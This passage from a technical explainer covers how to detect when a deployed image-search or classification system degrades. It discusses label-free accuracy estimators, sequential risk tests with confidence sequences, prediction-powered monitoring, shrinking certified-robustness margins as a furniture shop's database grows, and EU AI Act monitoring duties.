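Labelling takes time, so researchers have tried to estimate accuracy from unlabelled images. *Are Labels Always Necessary for Classifier Accuracy Evaluation?* (2020) found a rank correlation of −0.9 between a classifier's accuracy and the difference between its training and test images. Miao, Zheng and colleagues came second in a competition to predict classifier accuracy, with a root-mean-square error of 6.85 percentage points (*K-means Clustering Based Feature Consistency Alignment for Label-free Model Evaluation*, 2023). An estimate with that much error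 could easily miss a five-point fall in accuracy.

The estimates also depend on assumptions about what has changed. *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (2022) notes that one earlier method assumes only the inputs change, not how they relate to the labels, and that another requires knowing how common each label is. In retrieval, an estimator that uses only the queries would miss any fall in recall caused by new candidates.

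Image search has its own label-free predictors, but these rank queries by difficulty instead of estimating recall. *iQPP* (Poesina, Ionescu and Mothe, 2023) compared twelve of them on four datasets using Kendall's τ, which is 1 if the predicted and true rankings agree and 0 if they are unrelated. No predictor exceeded 0.65, and none was best on all four datasets. Without ties, a τ of 0.65 means the predictor puts about 82% of query pairs in the right order.

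Database growth could mislead at least one of these predictors, which groups the stored images into clusters and rates a query as easier if its cluster contains many closely packed images. If the shop adds 100 lookalikes of an armchair, the predictor may rate searches for that armchair as easier, even though their margins have shrunk.

*To Match or Not to Match* (2025) uses the number of matching points between the query and the first result to assess a search for a place. Few matches suggest a wrong result. The method may work less well for near-identical furniture, where a wrong product can share many points with the right one. The count also doesn't show how close the second result came.

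### A sequential test of the error rate

Podkopaev and Ramdas designed a test that raises an alarm only when a system's errors become clearly more frequent than at launch. It works with any error score between 0 and 1. For the furniture shop, a search could score 1 if the first result is wrong and 0 if it is right. The risk is the expected score. The null hypothesis is that the average risk in use never exceeds the launch risk by more than a tolerance ε:

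R̄ₜ ≤ R₀ + ε for every t

R₀ is the risk at launch, and R̄ₜ is the average risk over the first t live searches. The test has three steps:

1. Calculate an upper bound U on R₀ from a labelled sample.
2. After each labelled live search or batch, calculate a lower bound Lₜ on R̄ₜ.
3. Raise an alarm as soon as Lₜ is greater than U + ε.

Suppose the first result was wrong for 280 of 1,000 queries at launch. With a 5% error probability, Hoeffding's inequality gives an upper bound of 31.9% on the true error rate. If the shop tolerates an increase of five percentage points, the alarm goes off when Lₜ exceeds 36.9%.

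An ordinary lower bound is valid for a single check whose time is chosen in advance. If the shop checks it after every batch, each check adds another chance of a false alarm. In a simulation by Podkopaev and Ramdas, the error rate of an ordinary bound set at 10% soon rose above 10% under continuous checking. They therefore use a confidence sequence, a series of bounds that are all valid at once with a stated probability. If U and the sequence each have a 5% error probability, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 10%, however often the shop checks.

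A betting game shows how one error probability can cover unlimited checks. Suppose the shop wants to know whether more than 5% of its result lists miss, meaning they contain no right product. A program starts with a stake of 1 and multiplies it by 2.9 after each miss and by 0.9 after each success. If exactly 5% of lists miss, the average multiplier is 0.05 × 2.9 + 0.95 × 0.9 = 1, so the game is fair. The chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20. If it were higher, a gambler who stopped at 20 would make an average profit, which is impossible in a fair game.

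The same principle underlies the confidence sequence. The program could instead divide the error probability among the checks, much as the open-ended budget divides it among new candidates. Podkopaev and Ramdas found that this gives looser bounds because it ignores the overlap between successive checks. Hultberg and colleagues use time-uniform bounds to set the length of result lists rather than to raise alarms.

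The test needs correct labels for a representative sample of live searches, though the labels can arrive late or in batches. If customers report only failed searches, the shop will overestimate its error rate. The guarantee limits false alarms but not missed ones, so the absence of an alarm may just mean that the shop has labelled too few searches.

Podkopaev and Ramdas also tested a classifier that returns a set of possible labels, much as a search returns a list. They set it to miss the true label in at most 10% of cases and tolerated an increase of five percentage points. Of three levels of fog, only the heaviest consistently triggered an alarm. Lighter fog that is harmless by this measure could still shrink certified radii, as fog does for smoothed classifiers.

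### How long detection takes

An average over the whole period since launch responds slowly to changes in the error rate. Suppose the shop's first 1,000 live searches have an error rate of 28%, and the rate then jumps to 45%. The running average passes 33%, the launch risk plus the tolerance, 417 searches after the jump. It passes the alarm level of 36.9% about 1,100 searches after the jump, and later still once the program allows for sampling error in the live searches.

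In *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025) instead test the current risk, using a betting game whose stakes adapt to recent results. In the game above, a rise in misses from 5% to 15% would take about 50 labelled searches to detect. A rise to 7% would take roughly 800, even with the best stake. Their bound on the detection delay also grows if the change comes late, and they limit this effect by setting the stakes from recent observations only.

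The method was tested on satellite images taken over 16 years. A classifier was trained on the first 11 years, then monitored for how often its label sets missed the true land use in the last five. The miss rate dipped in the second of these five years, then rose steeply. The betting method had the shortest delays of the methods that guarantee a limit on false alarms. A plain running average, which has no such guarantee, raised some alarms too early.

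*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reduces the need for labels by using a second model to label most of the data and a small set of true labels to correct that model's bias. Suppose the second model is a vision model that marks 20% of 1,500 live searches as wrong. Staff check another 100 searches and find 30 wrong, but the model marks only 24 of the same 100 as wrong. Adding the 6-percentage-point difference gives a corrected estimate of 26%. The correction works whatever the quality of the second model, but a better model gives earlier alarms.

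In a test on images with increasing noise, each step supplied one labelled image and 15 unlabelled ones. The risk passed the limit at step 600. The combined method raised an alarm at about step 760, and the labels-only method at about step 800. A third method, which used no labels, raised no alarm. In a test on question answering, the risk passed the limit at step 280. The combined method raised an alarm at about step 500, and the labels-only method at about step 530. The unlabelled data shortened the delay by about 20% in the first test and 12% in the second. Zhang, Cai and colleagues accepted a 25% chance of a false alarm, and a stricter limit would lengthen the delays.

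*Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) gives a method that doesn't need labels. It replaces the true error with the classifier's own uncertainty and assumes that this uncertainty continues to separate errors from correct answers well enough. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) instead trains a second model to predict the first one's errors. Its guarantee assumes that the second model doesn't start wrongly flagging correct answers more often. On US census data from different states and years, this method detected 48% of harmful changes. The changes began at observation 3,300, and the average detection came at 3,727.

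Database growth could break both assumptions. A natural way to measure uncertainty in a search is by how narrowly the first result outscores the second. If the shop adds another photo of the right armchair, this margin may shrink even though the search has become safer. The program would then flag more correct searches than it did at launch.

### Constant recall, shrinking margins

Certified robustness can fall without affecting recall, so even a perfect measurement of recall can miss the loss. The table shows five test queries before and after the shop adds several near-duplicates. The bookcase query is the earlier example, and the radii for the other four use the same formula and settings.

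| Query | Margin, January → June | Certified radius, January → June |
|---|---|---|
| Bookcase | 0.40 → 0.10 | 0.21 → 0.02 |
| Desk | 0.30 → 0.25 | 0.15 → 0.11 |
| Sofa | 0.25 → 0.12 | 0.11 → 0.03 |
| Mirror | 0.20 → 0.05 | 0.08 → abstains |
| Lamp | −0.10 → −0.15 | wrong result both times |

The first result is right for four of the five queries in both months, so Recall@1 stays at 80%. Certified recall at a radius of 0.05 falls from 80% to 20%, because only the desk still qualifies. A sequential test of wrong first results would not detect this drop.

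### Signals that follow the certificates

The loss appears earliest in the distribution of margins. A certified radius of 0.1 requires an estimated margin of 0.23 in this setting, so the shop can track how many test queries have margins above 0.23 and how many of those are only just above it. The average margin is less useful because a few very wide margins can hide losses among the rest. The procedure for updating certificates already supplies these margins after every upload.

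The abstention rate is simple to record, but the shop can compare it over time only if the noise level and the number of copies stay fixed. Even then, the rate can fall when searches get worse. If the mirror's margin dropped from 0.05 to −0.02, the system would give a wrong result instead of abstaining, and the abstention rate would return to zero.

Certified recall on a fresh sample of queries also reflects changes in what customers search for. Suppose certified recall was 60% in January. In June, on the current database, it is 55% for the January queries and 48% for new ones. Changes to the database account for five points of the loss and the change in queries for another seven, apart from sampling error, which is about three points either way with 1,000 new queries.

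The test by Podkopaev and Ramdas can monitor certified recall directly. Each search would score 0 if it returned a correct match with a certificate at the chosen radius, and 1 otherwise. In the example above, the average score rises from 20% to 80%. An alarm would mean that the shop should update the stored certificates or certify fresh queries.

Without labels, the shop could instead take a random sample of live searches and count how many get no rank certificate for their first result. This needs no assumption about how uncertainty relates to errors, but it would count a certified wrong result as a success. At three minutes per query, one graphics card could check about 480 searches a day.

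The papers on certified retrieval discussed here don't test how early any of these signals would reveal a loss in a growing database.

### Legal monitoring duties

For some systems, monitoring will be a legal duty. The EU's AI Act classes remote biometric identification, such as matching the faces of passers-by against a database, as a high-risk use where it is permitted. Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, and Article 26 requires the organisation that uses it to monitor its operation. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for remote biometric identification and 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. The Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness,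 but not a mathematical proof. A "certificate" under the Act is an outside assessor's confirmation that a system meets the legal requirements, and can remain valid for up to four years for this kind of system, whereas a mathematical certificate may stop applying as soon as someone adds another face to the database.
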